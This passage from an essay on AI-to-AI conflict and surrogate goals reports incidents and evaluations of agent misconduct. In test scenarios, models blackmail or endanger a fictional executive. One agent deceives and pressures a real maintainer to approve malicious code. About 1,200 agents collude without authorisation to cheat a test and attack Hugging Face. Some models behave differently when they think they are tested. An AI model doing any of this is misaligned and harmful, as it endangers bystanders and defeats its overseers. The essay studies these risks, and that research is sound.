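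The models may also have suspected that they were being tested. In 500 runs, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed Johnson in about 59 of the 107 runs it classified as real, compared with about 21 of the 324 it classified as an evaluation. This suggests that tests could underestimate how often models would blackmail someone in a real situation, although a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what determines its behaviour.

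Explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage, and to protect human safety and confidential information, cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

Some of the harmful responses were not threats. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 told Johnson's wife about the affair, and in another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole company. After that, neither model could use the threat of exposure to influence him. In a more extreme and even less realistic scenario, Johnson was trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. Claude Opus 4 did so in 65% of runs. In Schelling's terms, this is closer to brute force than to the power to hurt, because it removes the person in the way without changing his mind.

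In the blackmail scenario, the threats against Johnson were meant to change his own decision, so he was a target, not a bystander. The figures cover only the 16 models that Anthropic tested, and developers have released many newer ones since.

### Pressure on a real outsider

Unlike Johnson, the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured in July 2026 was a real person. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about a fifth), though most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

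That agent was trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI describes deception and social pressure but no threat to hurt the maintainer, so this was manipulation, not extortion. The incident is still relevant because the agent involved a stranger who had nothing to do with the test but could help it finish its task, and nobody had told it to deceive people. An AI that threatened a town's residents to influence another AI would also be using bystanders to reach its goal, but it would go further by threatening them.

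AISI tested the agents under unusual conditions, with internet access and without some of the protections that the public versions have. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. Anthropic had deliberately put Alex in a similar position. However, the agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed. AISI does not yet know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and it has no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests.

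### How well do models bargain?

When two AIs have to divide something and people are not under pressure, today's models are competent but uneven. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents in a bargaining game. Agents based on GPT-4o, now an old model, could do as well as people, while the statistical agents did best. But people and models reached similar results in different ways, which could matter more when the stakes are higher. An agent risks being exploited if it concedes too readily and rejected if it demands too much. Alice and Bob faced the same choice when each had to commit to demanding 60 or 40.

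*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies bargaining over several resources at once, where both sides can gain from a good trade. Its agents did poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions. Agents that cannot make credible commitments may have a reason to deceive or manipulate each other, so the paper explores whether contracts that the agents negotiate and carry out themselves could help.

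Poor bargaining by current models is weak evidence for the theory of conflict. The theory is about agents that fight even though they are good at bargaining, whereas a current model may miss a deal because it did not notice that one was possible. Better models would notice such deals, but they might still fight for the reasons the theory describes.

### What happens when models can read each other's programs?

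Much of the theory assumes that agents can inspect each other's programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore always scores more by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

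The researchers asked each model to read the code of 239 programs that people had written to play this game repeatedly, and to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing program names. It was right 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by their labels. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

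That is good reading comprehension, but it is far less accurate than the near-perfect prediction in some of the theory. In Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, refusal stopped being the best policy once the blackmailer's error rate passed 0.1%. o4-mini misjudged at least 12% of the programs. These figures measure different kinds of error, and newer models may well do better, but an agent relying on predictions this rough would often misjudge whether its opponent would give in.

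In a second experiment, agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Over ten rounds, each agent could see its opponent's previous program and the results so far, and could rewrite its own program. Some agents were told simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. The third group tried to exploit opponents most often and was the only one that regularly wrote misleading programs, but it did not score much better than its opponents.

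Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate a population in which more successful types of agent spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle into either cooperation or deception. In a game where players collect coins and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, purely self-interested agents took over. Reading each other's code therefore made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

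The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first round, then relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds. Relying on history may work well for agents that meet repeatedly, but it would not help in a single dispute with enormous stakes, which is the case that worries DiGiovanni. The agents also could not threaten anyone outside the game.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have more often studied threats between models through war games. In an early example, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Those models are long out of date.

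In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, some against each other and some against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The signal could be a bluff, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

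At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when losing.

In the games between copies of the same model, credible threats did not always prevent escalation. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rated each other's threats as highly credible, but they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. Each pairing played only one such game, so the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the view that credibility can lead to either peace or war, depending on what each side is expected to do.

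Restraint also varied with the situation. In its four games against other models without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually cautious and lost every time. In eight games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not be the only cause. Even so, a developer who had seen only the games without a deadline would have been misled about how the model behaves.

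In one of the games with a deadline, Gemini 3 Flash ordered GPT-5.2's country, State Alpha, to cease all operations. Otherwise, it wrote, "we will execute a full strategic nuclear launch against Alpha's population centers". As in the threat against the town, one AI threatened people to change another AI's decision. But the people were fictional, and both models were playing national leaders. This exchange shows that a model can produce such a threat in a role that invites it, but gives little indication of whether it would threaten real people on behalf of a real principal. The threat seems to have failed, because GPT-5.2 won both of its deadline games in that scenario, according to Payne's results.

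GPT-5.2 itself never threatened civilians. In another game, it planned several nuclear strikes that would avoid population centres, but one of the simulation's random accidents turned the attack into full nuclear war. A real agent could likewise harm bystanders it meant to spare.

The design of the game probably encouraged aggression. Every game had a winner, so the players had little to gain from a compromise that helped both countries. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Some behavior that seems to reflect a model's character may just reflect the role it was assigned.

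In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler situation on a much larger scale. They asked eight models to advise a country in 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers.

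The number of choices in each game may partly explain the gap between those low percentages and Payne's results. The two sides in Payne's games together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it at least once. The actual figure was 95%, more than twice as high, so the contest itself, the roles or the differences between the models must also have mattered.

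The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on just 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models were most likely to choose a nuclear option when advising North Korea. With this much variation, one run of a crisis game is weak evidence of what a model would do in the next. The benchmark is also limited as a test of conflict because no opponent ever replies.

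It is also hard to tell how aggressive the models are without a human comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite a war game between the United States and China in which Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. That game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether experts would have been more restrained than the models in Payne's scenarios.

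### When agents help each other

Agents sometimes cooperate instead of competing. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without authorisation to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the others.

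In a smaller example from AISI's own test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

These agents had good reason to cooperate, because they faced similar tasks and one could succeed without making another fail. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were also copies of the same model. According to Greenblatt, an unreleased OpenAI model was the main one involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The incident therefore does not show that agents working for rival principals would cooperate.

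In Payne's games, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 still went to nuclear war quickly. Unlike the OpenAI agents, they had opposing roles. A role-playing game and a cybersecurity test are too different for a firm comparison, but together they suggest that agents' goals in a situation may matter more than how similar the agents are.

The agents cooperated to attack Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Preventing conflict between AIs would remove one reason to harm bystanders, but people could still be in the way of a goal the AIs shared.

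### Tests of commitment

Tests aimed directly at the theory of AI conflict have barely begun, apart from experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues on surrogate goals in language models. The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda includes plans to test how models reason about *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to bargaining that leave no party worse off. The Center wants to find cases in which a model recommends a commitment that would unwisely rule out such a change later. In its summer update, the Center announced a brief report on its first tests of whether models are willing to make commitments.

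The agenda's only evidence about current models is an informal observation that they mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. The Center expects that clear mistakes may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how much the results will reveal about future AIs. A model that makes a reckless commitment because it misunderstands the game may stop doing so once it understands. Theorists worry most about commitments that an agent makes after understanding the game well, and current models may not be capable enough for researchers to test for these.

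## Can an AI be given a goal that draws threats away from people?

Alice can still spend $500 to destroy $10,000 of the residents' property, and she still demands $1,000 from Bob. Suppose Bob changes his agent so that it treats a threat to burn $500 of Alice's own money exactly as it treats a threat to spend $500 on harming the town. If it would have given in to the threat against the town four times out of five, it now gives in to the threat to burn money just as often. Alice is therefore just as likely to get the $1,000 if she threatens to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she follows through, she loses $500 and the town is unharmed.

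The agent's new aversion to burned money is a surrogate goal. The threat against the town is the *default threat*, the one Alice would normally make, and the threat to burn money is the *surrogate threat* that replaces it. The table shows the average result of each threat if the agent gives in 80% of the time and Alice always follows through when it doesn't.

| | Default threat | Surrogate threat |
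|---|---|---|
| Residents lose | $2,000 | $0 |
| Bob loses | $800 | $800 |
| Alice gains | $700 | $700 |

Bob pays as often as before, so a surrogate goal does not prevent extortion. Baumann accepts this and suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences. Since Bob saves no money in this example, he has a reason to make the change only if he cares about the residents or somebody requires him to protect them.

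Alice has no reason to resist the change, because she loses nothing from it. A policy of refusing every threat would cost her money, and Baumann worries that threateners might punish agents for adopting one. The punishment would have to harm something the agent already cared about, because otherwise it couldn't deter the agent from adopting the policy.

In the main example of Baumann's 2017 post on surrogate goals, a woman who wants to stay alive also comes to care strongly that nobody makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Baumann wonders whether people's anger at the burning of flags or holy books works a little like a surrogate goal. People can't easily change what they care about in this way, but developers may have more control over what an AI cares about. Oesterheld later generalized the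 idea into the theory of safe Pareto improvements.

### What has to be true for it to work

Burning the money has to cost Alice as much as harming the town would. If it cost her less, for example because only harming the town could send her to prison, more people would try extortion. If it cost her more, she would go on threatening the town. Baumann calls a surrogate goal *threatener-neutral* if it makes threats neither more nor less attractive. This is hard to maintain. If the surrogate goal concerns platinum spheres, for instance, new mining technology might make them cheap. Money is easier to adjust, since the agent can choose to respond only if Alice threatens to burn as much as harming the town would cost her. But the agent still has to estimate that cost, including her risk of arrest.

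The agent also has to respond equally to both threats. If it gave in to the surrogate threat only 70% of the time, Alice would gain an average of $550 from making it and $700 from threatening the town, so she would threaten the town.

When the two threats are worth exactly the same to Alice, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda therefore proposes making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper. If the agent treated burning $490 as equivalent to spending $500 on harming the town, Alice would gain $702 on average instead of $700, a small advantage that Bob would give her in return for the town's safety.

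Alice might instead make both threats at once to put more pressure on the agent. Baumann suggests making the surrogate goal open-ended, so that the more money she burns, the more the agent minds. She could then increase the pressure by threatening to burn $5,000, without involving the town.

The surrogate goal should also not affect the agent's behaviour when nobody is making threats. Bob does not want his agent to spend time stopping strangers from burning banknotes. Baumann prefers a goal that stays inactive until someone makes a threat, but this requires the agent to recognise threats, which is difficult for the reasons given earlier.

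### Will Alice believe it?

A surrogate goal is harder to believe if it doesn't affect the agent's ordinary behavior, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. People usually infer what an agent cares about from what it does. An agent that protects the town in every storm gives Alice plenty of evidence that it cares about the town. If it has never tried to prevent money from being burned, she may suspect that the surrogate goal is a trick. The agent could show that the goal is sincere by spending some of Bob's money on preventing fires in bank vaults, but this would be wasteful.

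Even a small doubt about whether the surrogate goal is real can make a large difference. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 5% chance that the goal is fake and the agent will ignore her. She then expects it to give in to the surrogate threat 76% of the time instead of 80%. To make that threat as good for her as threatening the town, the agent would have to accept a threat to burn $250 instead of $500. If her doubt reaches 12.5%, lowering that amount further is not enough, because she would gain no more than $700 on average from the surrogate threat even if it cost her nothing to carry out.

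Once the agent has a surrogate goal, it has a reason to hide the goal, because anyone who knows about it can use it to make threats. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into the AI from the start. Advanced AIs might also be able to check each other's goals by running accurate simulations. If Alice still doesn't believe the agent, she will threaten the town and the agent will respond as it would have without the surrogate goal, so the goal neither helps nor does harm.

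Yudkowsky objects that an AI would have a reason to remove its decoy. Baumann replies that developers could make the agent care about keeping its modified goals, but admits that it is not clear how. Making any further change impossible could be a mistake if the agent later had a good reason to change. An updateless agent might not need a new goal, because it could adopt the policy of taking surrogate threats seriously and stick to it. The difficulty would then be whether Alice can tell that the agent will stick to this policy.

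### Tests on language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models. They tested only one of the conditions above, whether a model can be made to respond equally to both kinds of threat.

They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected most of them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its online directory. In the default version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant if the owner refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost. Every scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatener would waste the money on something like baking pineapple pizzas. A model with a surrogate goal should take the default and surrogate threats seriously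 and ignore the pointless one.

In early trials, the models responded poorly to threats. Some never gave in, which would have made the test trivial, since a model that refuses everything already treats both threats equally. Others gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often gave in to these as much as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that this comes from the models' training text. If a character in a story threatens to bake nine very salty loaves, the other character probably has some reason to mind. Anyone could extort such a model by threatening something silly and easy to carry out. The researchers added instructions telling the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore ineffective ones, so the results do not show how the models would have behaved without them.

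The researchers compared four ways of giving a model the surrogate goal:

- **A simple prompt** told the model to treat the burning of money like an equally expensive threat against its user, and gave examples.
- **Fine-tuning** trained the model further on sample answers. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 69 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 32.
- **The three-step method** divided the work between separate calls to a model. One call checked whether the threatener was threatening to burn its own money. If so, another rewrote the scenario with an ordinary threat of the same cost. The last call answered the rewritten scenario without any sign that it had ever been different.
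- **The three-step method with fine-tuned rewriting** used a version of GPT-3.5 trained specifically for the middle step.

For each scenario, the researchers collected 20 answers and counted how often the model gave in. They compared how often it gave in to the surrogate threat after the change with how often it gave in to the default threat before the change. If a model gave in to the default threat 5 times out of 20 and to the surrogate threat 8 times, the rates would differ by 0.15, and the squared difference would be 0.0225. The researchers measured success by averaging the squared differences across scenarios and subtracting the amount expected by chance, since even two identical models would differ slightly in 20 answers. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

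Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with the three-step method close behind. The simple prompt did much worse, and the order was the same for every model the researchers compared. The simple prompt also changed the responses to default threats, which the other two methods left almost unchanged. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many of the threats for the three-step method that the researchers had answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios, too few to judge the method on that model. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 worked better with its own answers than with GPT-4's.

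Next, the researchers tested whether the surrogate goal changed the model's behavior when nobody was making a threat. They wrote 1,216 such scenarios in which somebody might burn money. In 950 the fire would be an accident, and in the other 266 someone meant to burn the money, often as performance art. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the model's chance of trying to save the money.

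| Method | Typical change |
|---|---|
| Three-step method | at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | a little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning, combined with the simple prompt | about 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | more than 10 points |

The researchers consider a change of more than 10 points unacceptable for most purposes. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, mostly because it refused to answer more often, but GPT-4 was unaffected. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests. The three-step method was the best overall because it came close to fine-tuning on the main test and had the fewest side effects.

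The three-step method may also be easier for a threatener to trust. Someone who could inspect the three calls would see that the last one's input doesn't include which kind of threat the agent received. Inspecting a fine-tuned model to confirm that it will respond equally to each kind of threat is much harder. The experiments did not test this, because they included no threateners who had to be convinced.

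The scenarios were also simpler than most real disputes. The agent could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious default threat to match. A business facing a hostile advertising campaign could also run its own advertisements, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response would be when the threatener is only burning money.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the experiments provide little evidence about how much help current models would need. Newer models may follow a long prompt more reliably, which could narrow the gap between the methods. Each model was also told to act only for its user, who was the target of the threat. The experiments therefore show that a model can treat burned money like harm to its own principal. To protect the town, a model would have to treat burned money like harm to strangers, which its principal might care about much less.

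### When Alice knows something the agent doesn't

Suppose Bob's agent thinks that harming the town would cost Alice $500, but she has found a way to do it for $350. She will then prefer to threaten the town, and the agent won't know why its surrogate goal has failed. Making the surrogate threat cheaper for Alice would help, but it would also strengthen her bargaining position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) works out how much bargaining power the target would lose.

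The model assumes that Alice and Bob split the gains from avoiding conflict according to the Nash bargaining solution. If Alice's threat is fully credible, each dollar the surrogate goal saves her therefore raises Bob's payment by 50 cents. The following table applies Baumann's formulas to the case where the true cost of each threat is normally distributed around the agent's estimate, with a standard deviation of $100. The discount is how much cheaper the agent makes the surrogate threat on average.

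| Average discount | Chance that Alice prefers the surrogate threat | Average increase in Bob's payment |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $28 |
| $100 | 76% | $60 |
| $200 | 92% | $103 |
| $300 | 98% | $150 |

If Alice carries out 5% of her threats and each one carried out does $10,000 of damage, a threat against the town causes $500 of damage on average. A $200 discount prevents about $461 of this and costs Bob $103, the best result of the four. Raising the discount to $300 would prevent another $31 of damage but cost Bob another $47.

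However, the agent may not count the residents' losses in full. If it counts only a fifth of them, as in the earlier example, preventing all the damage is worth just $100 to it. Its best choice in the table is then no discount, which leaves Alice threatening the town half the time. The people who benefit from the discount do not pay for it, so an agent that cares only a little about them will make it too small.

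Baumann concludes that when there is private information, a target must lose some bargaining power to deflect nearly all threats. For some targets, giving up any bargaining power for this would not be worthwhile. It could still be worth giving up a lot to deflect threats of very great harm.

Alice may also be unsure how much the agent minds burned money, even if she is certain that it does. In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (2019), Baumann shows that Alice's attitude to risk matters in this case. If she cares only about her average gain, the surrogate goal needs to look slightly more vulnerable on average than the town. If she likes to gamble, uncertainty makes the surrogate goal a more attractive target. If she is cautious, the surrogate goal may have to look far more vulnerable than the town.

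In one of Baumann's examples, threatening a target with vulnerability *x* is worth 1 − 1/*x* to the threatener. She loses heavily if the target turns out to be hardly vulnerable, but gains little from extra vulnerability once it is high. Suppose the agent's vulnerability to threats against the town is known to be 1, which makes such a threat worth 0. If there is an even chance that its vulnerability to the surrogate threat is only 0.5, the surrogate threat is worth −1 in that case. In the other case it can't be worth more than 1, however vulnerable the agent is, so on average it is never worth more than the threat against the town. Baumann does not know whether real threateners have preferences like this, but a surrogate goal that people have never seen tested is likely to leave a cautious threatener with doubts.

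### Would everyone become more aggressive?

A surrogate goal makes conflict less harmful, which may encourage the parties to take more risks. Once Alice threatens only to burn her own money, Bob would be better off if his agent always refused, because he would keep his $1,000 and the town would be safe. But if Alice expects Bob to make his agent more stubborn, she will go back to threatening the town.

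Vojtěch Kovařík, a researcher who has examined the case against surrogate goals, illustrates the problem with a merchant's caravan and a gang of bandits. Normally the bandits carry real weapons and the caravan gives in. Suppose the caravan offers to treat unarmed bandits as if they were armed, so that nobody gets hurt and less cargo is ruined. The merchant chooses the caravan's instructions, and the bandits choose whether to accept the offer. The merchant's payoff is listed first.

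| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the caravan kept giving in, the change would raise each side's payoff from 3 to 4. But once the bandits come unarmed, the merchant can get 9 by telling the caravan to resist. The bandits then get −1, which is better than the −2 they would get from an armed fight, so resisting unarmed bandits is the only Nash equilibrium. If the bandits can anticipate this and commit first, they will keep their weapons and force the caravan to give in.

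With these payoffs, resisting is better on average whenever more than half of the bandits are unarmed. If many merchants send out caravans and copy whichever instructions earn the most, resistance will spread even if nobody plans it or understands why it works. A caravan that has learned to resist may then meet bandits who are still armed, leading to the bloody fight that the arrangement was meant to prevent. Similarly, an agent that learned to resist because most threateners only burned money could get a town destroyed by resisting one that was threatening the town.

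The result is better if the bandits can become farmers and earn 1, because resistance then makes banditry pointless. But Kovařík notes that the same payoffs could describe a useful service, such as rangers who demand a fee for keeping a forest free of monsters. If travellers stop paying, the rangers leave and nobody can use the route, so both sides are worse off than under the original arrangement.

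In the discussion that followed, another researcher objected that the caravan could commit to more than equal treatment. It could work out what it would do if all bandits were armed, then do exactly that when they are not. The merchant could not change the instructions later. Kovařík agreed that this would solve the problem but did not see how people could make such a commitment. A world where nobody had thought of unarmed robbery might be so different that no one could say what the caravan would have done there. He thought such a commitment was more realistic for a very advanced AI.

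Oesterheld, who also replied, thought some people could already do this. Two companies in a dispute could each hire a lawyer and sign a contract to pay the lawyers according to the results of a harmless version of the conflict. The lawyers would know it was harmless, but they would have no reason to take more risks than usual because their pay would depend on the results. The weakness is that a company that knows the conflict is harmless may hire a more aggressive lawyer. Bob's agent is in a similar position to the lawyer. If it really dislikes burned money, it has no reason to become more stubborn, but Bob may have a reason to choose a more stubborn agent or train it to be one.

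Kovařík concludes that surrogate goals will help in some settings and fail in others. He guesses, with about 75% confidence, that they are a new form of things people already do, such as limiting a quarrel to shouting or a fight to fists. If so, they would have similar benefits and limits, although AIs might use them more effectively than people do because AIs can be more transparent and make firmer commitments.

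### Why the order matters

Suppose Bob sets a limit on Monday on how much his agent may pay any extortionist, then gives the agent a surrogate goal on Tuesday. He may set a very low limit because he knows that refusing will soon do no real damage. If he instead installs the surrogate goal first and lets the agent set the limit, the agent will treat burned money as a real loss and choose more carefully.

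For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Baumann gives another reason to adopt them early. If the agent later commits to refusing threats, others who want to punish it for this may direct the punishment at the surrogate goal.

Bob might make sure that his agent demands the same amount whether or not the other side uses surrogate threats, but this may not be enough. The agent might demand 60% of a disputed resource only because it expects most opponents to use surrogate threats, when it would demand 50% from an opponent it knew would make only real ones. If it then meets such an opponent, its higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. The Center has not settled whether an agent must also avoid this for others to have a reason to cooperate. An early developer that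 hard-codes its system's demands could therefore spoil a surrogate goal that a later version adopts.

### When other people get involved

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a problem that their experiments did not cover. A default threat against one party may also affect a third party, while a simple surrogate threat would not. Threats against bystanders will often have this problem. The residents of a threatened town, for example, have relatives, insurers and a government, and other AI agents may care about them too.

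In the earlier example, retaliation by five other agents raised Alice's cost of harming the town to $3,000, so her threat was worth making only if Bob's agent was more than 75% likely to give in. But those agents have no reason to punish her for burning her own money. If Bob's agent takes a threat to burn $500 seriously, that threat is worth making as long as the agent is more than a third likely to give in. Some threats that the five would have deterred are now worth making, so Bob loses more money to extortion, although the town is safer. Bob's agent could insist that Alice threaten to burn $3,000 instead, but it would then have to predict how all five would react to an attack that never happens.

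A third party can also make the surrogate threat less attractive. Suppose the city government would pay Alice another $1,000 to spare the town. Threatening the town could then bring her $2,000, while threatening to burn money would bring her only $1,000 because it would influence only Bob's agent. She would have good reason to keep threatening the town unless the city adopted the same surrogate goal.

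Baumann describes a similar difficulty for a family whose members all want a particular member to stay alive. If each chooses a different surrogate goal, a threat to kill that person still puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat against any one surrogate goal puts pressure on only one member. So agents would need to share a surrogate goal if they care about the same people, and to have different ones if they don't. Baumann does not know how they could coordinate on this. Some might also choose an unusual surrogate goal, hoping that threateners would target the others instead.

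Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that in cases like these, researchers could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat, instead of checking whether the target gives matching answers. To test whether a surrogate goal protected the town, researchers would have to include the city, the five agents and anyone else who might pay Alice or retaliate in the measurement.

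## Can the parties agree in advance to make a failed negotiation less harmful?

Surrogate goals reduce the harm done by threats, and Alice and Bob could similarly reduce the harm done by clashing demands. In the 60/40 game, two demands for 60 lead to a fight worth 30 to each side. Alice and Bob could agree beforehand to toss a coin for the whole prize of 100 instead of fighting, which would give each of them 50 on average. Single combat between champions sometimes took the place of a battle, and the Center on Long-Term Risk treats it as an imperfect precedent.

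However, this agreement changes what Alice will demand. If Bob locks in 60 with probability *q*, locking in 60 now gives her an average of 50*q* + 60 × (1 − *q*), or 60 − 10*q*. That is more than 40 for any *q*, so she always demands 60. If she would otherwise have demanded 40, the agreement leaves Bob with 50 instead of 60, so he may refuse to sign it. If Alice has already locked in 60 because she expected him to sign, they may have a real fight that they would otherwise have avoided.

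If both sides kept bargaining as though a clash still meant a fight, the coin toss would be safe for Bob, making it a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI). Let *p* be the programs the parties would have bargained with, and *U*ᵢ(*p*) the payoff party *i* would have received. An SPI is a rule *f* that replaces every possible *p* with new programs *f*(*p*) such that *U*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*) for every party, and at least one party does strictly better for some *p*. However the parties would have bargained, the SPI leaves none of them worse off, so they do not have to agree on what is fair or on how the negotiation would have gone.

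### Two countries and a desert

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each country decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert or hold back. Aliceland's payoff is listed first.

| | Army, demands | Army, holds back | No army, demands | No army, holds back |
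|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demands** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, holds back** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is better for each country whatever the other does, so both will raise one. If both then demand the desert, they go to war and get −3 each. The two parliaments do not know whether to demand it, so each leaves the decision to a commission of experts that it trusts more than itself. If each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's only symmetric equilibrium, there would still be a war one time in 16. But the parliaments may have no idea whether the commissions would behave this way.

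The parliaments can still do better by changing their commissions' instructions. Each parliament forbids its commission to raise an army, and rewards it as though two unarmed demands were as bad as a war. The commissions now face the same payoffs as they did with armies: −3 each if both demand, 2 for the one that demands and 0 for the other if only one does, and 1 each if neither does. They should therefore make the same choices as before. But if both demand, they have no armies to fight with, so the countries get 1 each instead of −3. Every other result stays the same. In effect, each parliament has given its commission a surrogate goal. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives a matching one, since an unarmed country would otherwise be open to invasion.

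The parliaments could instead have agreed that neither would demand the desert, which would give each a payoff of 1. But a parliament that expected the other side to back down would refuse, because it would give up a payoff of 2. Under the new instructions, it still gets 2 if the other side backs down.

The argument depends on two assumptions about the commissions. First, they never choose a *strictly dominated* action, one that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and removing such actions from the game does not affect their choices. Second, they play *isomorphic* games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if one can be turned into the other by renaming the actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

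Both assumptions are mild by the standards of game theory, because they don't specify which equilibrium the commissions would choose, or whether they would reach one. The assumption about isomorphic games is easier to doubt in practice. A commission that knows nobody will die may take a harder line than its rewards alone would justify. The experiments on surrogate goals in language models tested something close to this assumption, and a simple prompt often failed to make a model treat a harmless threat like a real one.

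One party can sometimes change only its own agent's instructions. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot does better by stealing the resource, so the second guards it closely, which slows both robots down. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal and adjust its rewards so that it still chooses between projects as before. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource, and both owners gain.

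### Raising every payoff in proportion

Rewriting an agent's rewards works only if its principal does not secretly promise it something else. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that are *verifiable ex post*, meaning that others can tell from the players' actions whether the promises were kept, such as a promise not to use a certain weapon. Another kind of promise uses a *token game*, in which the players only announce moves, for instance by writing them down and revealing them simultaneously. The announcements have no effect by themselves, but the players have promised what they will really do after each combination of announced moves.

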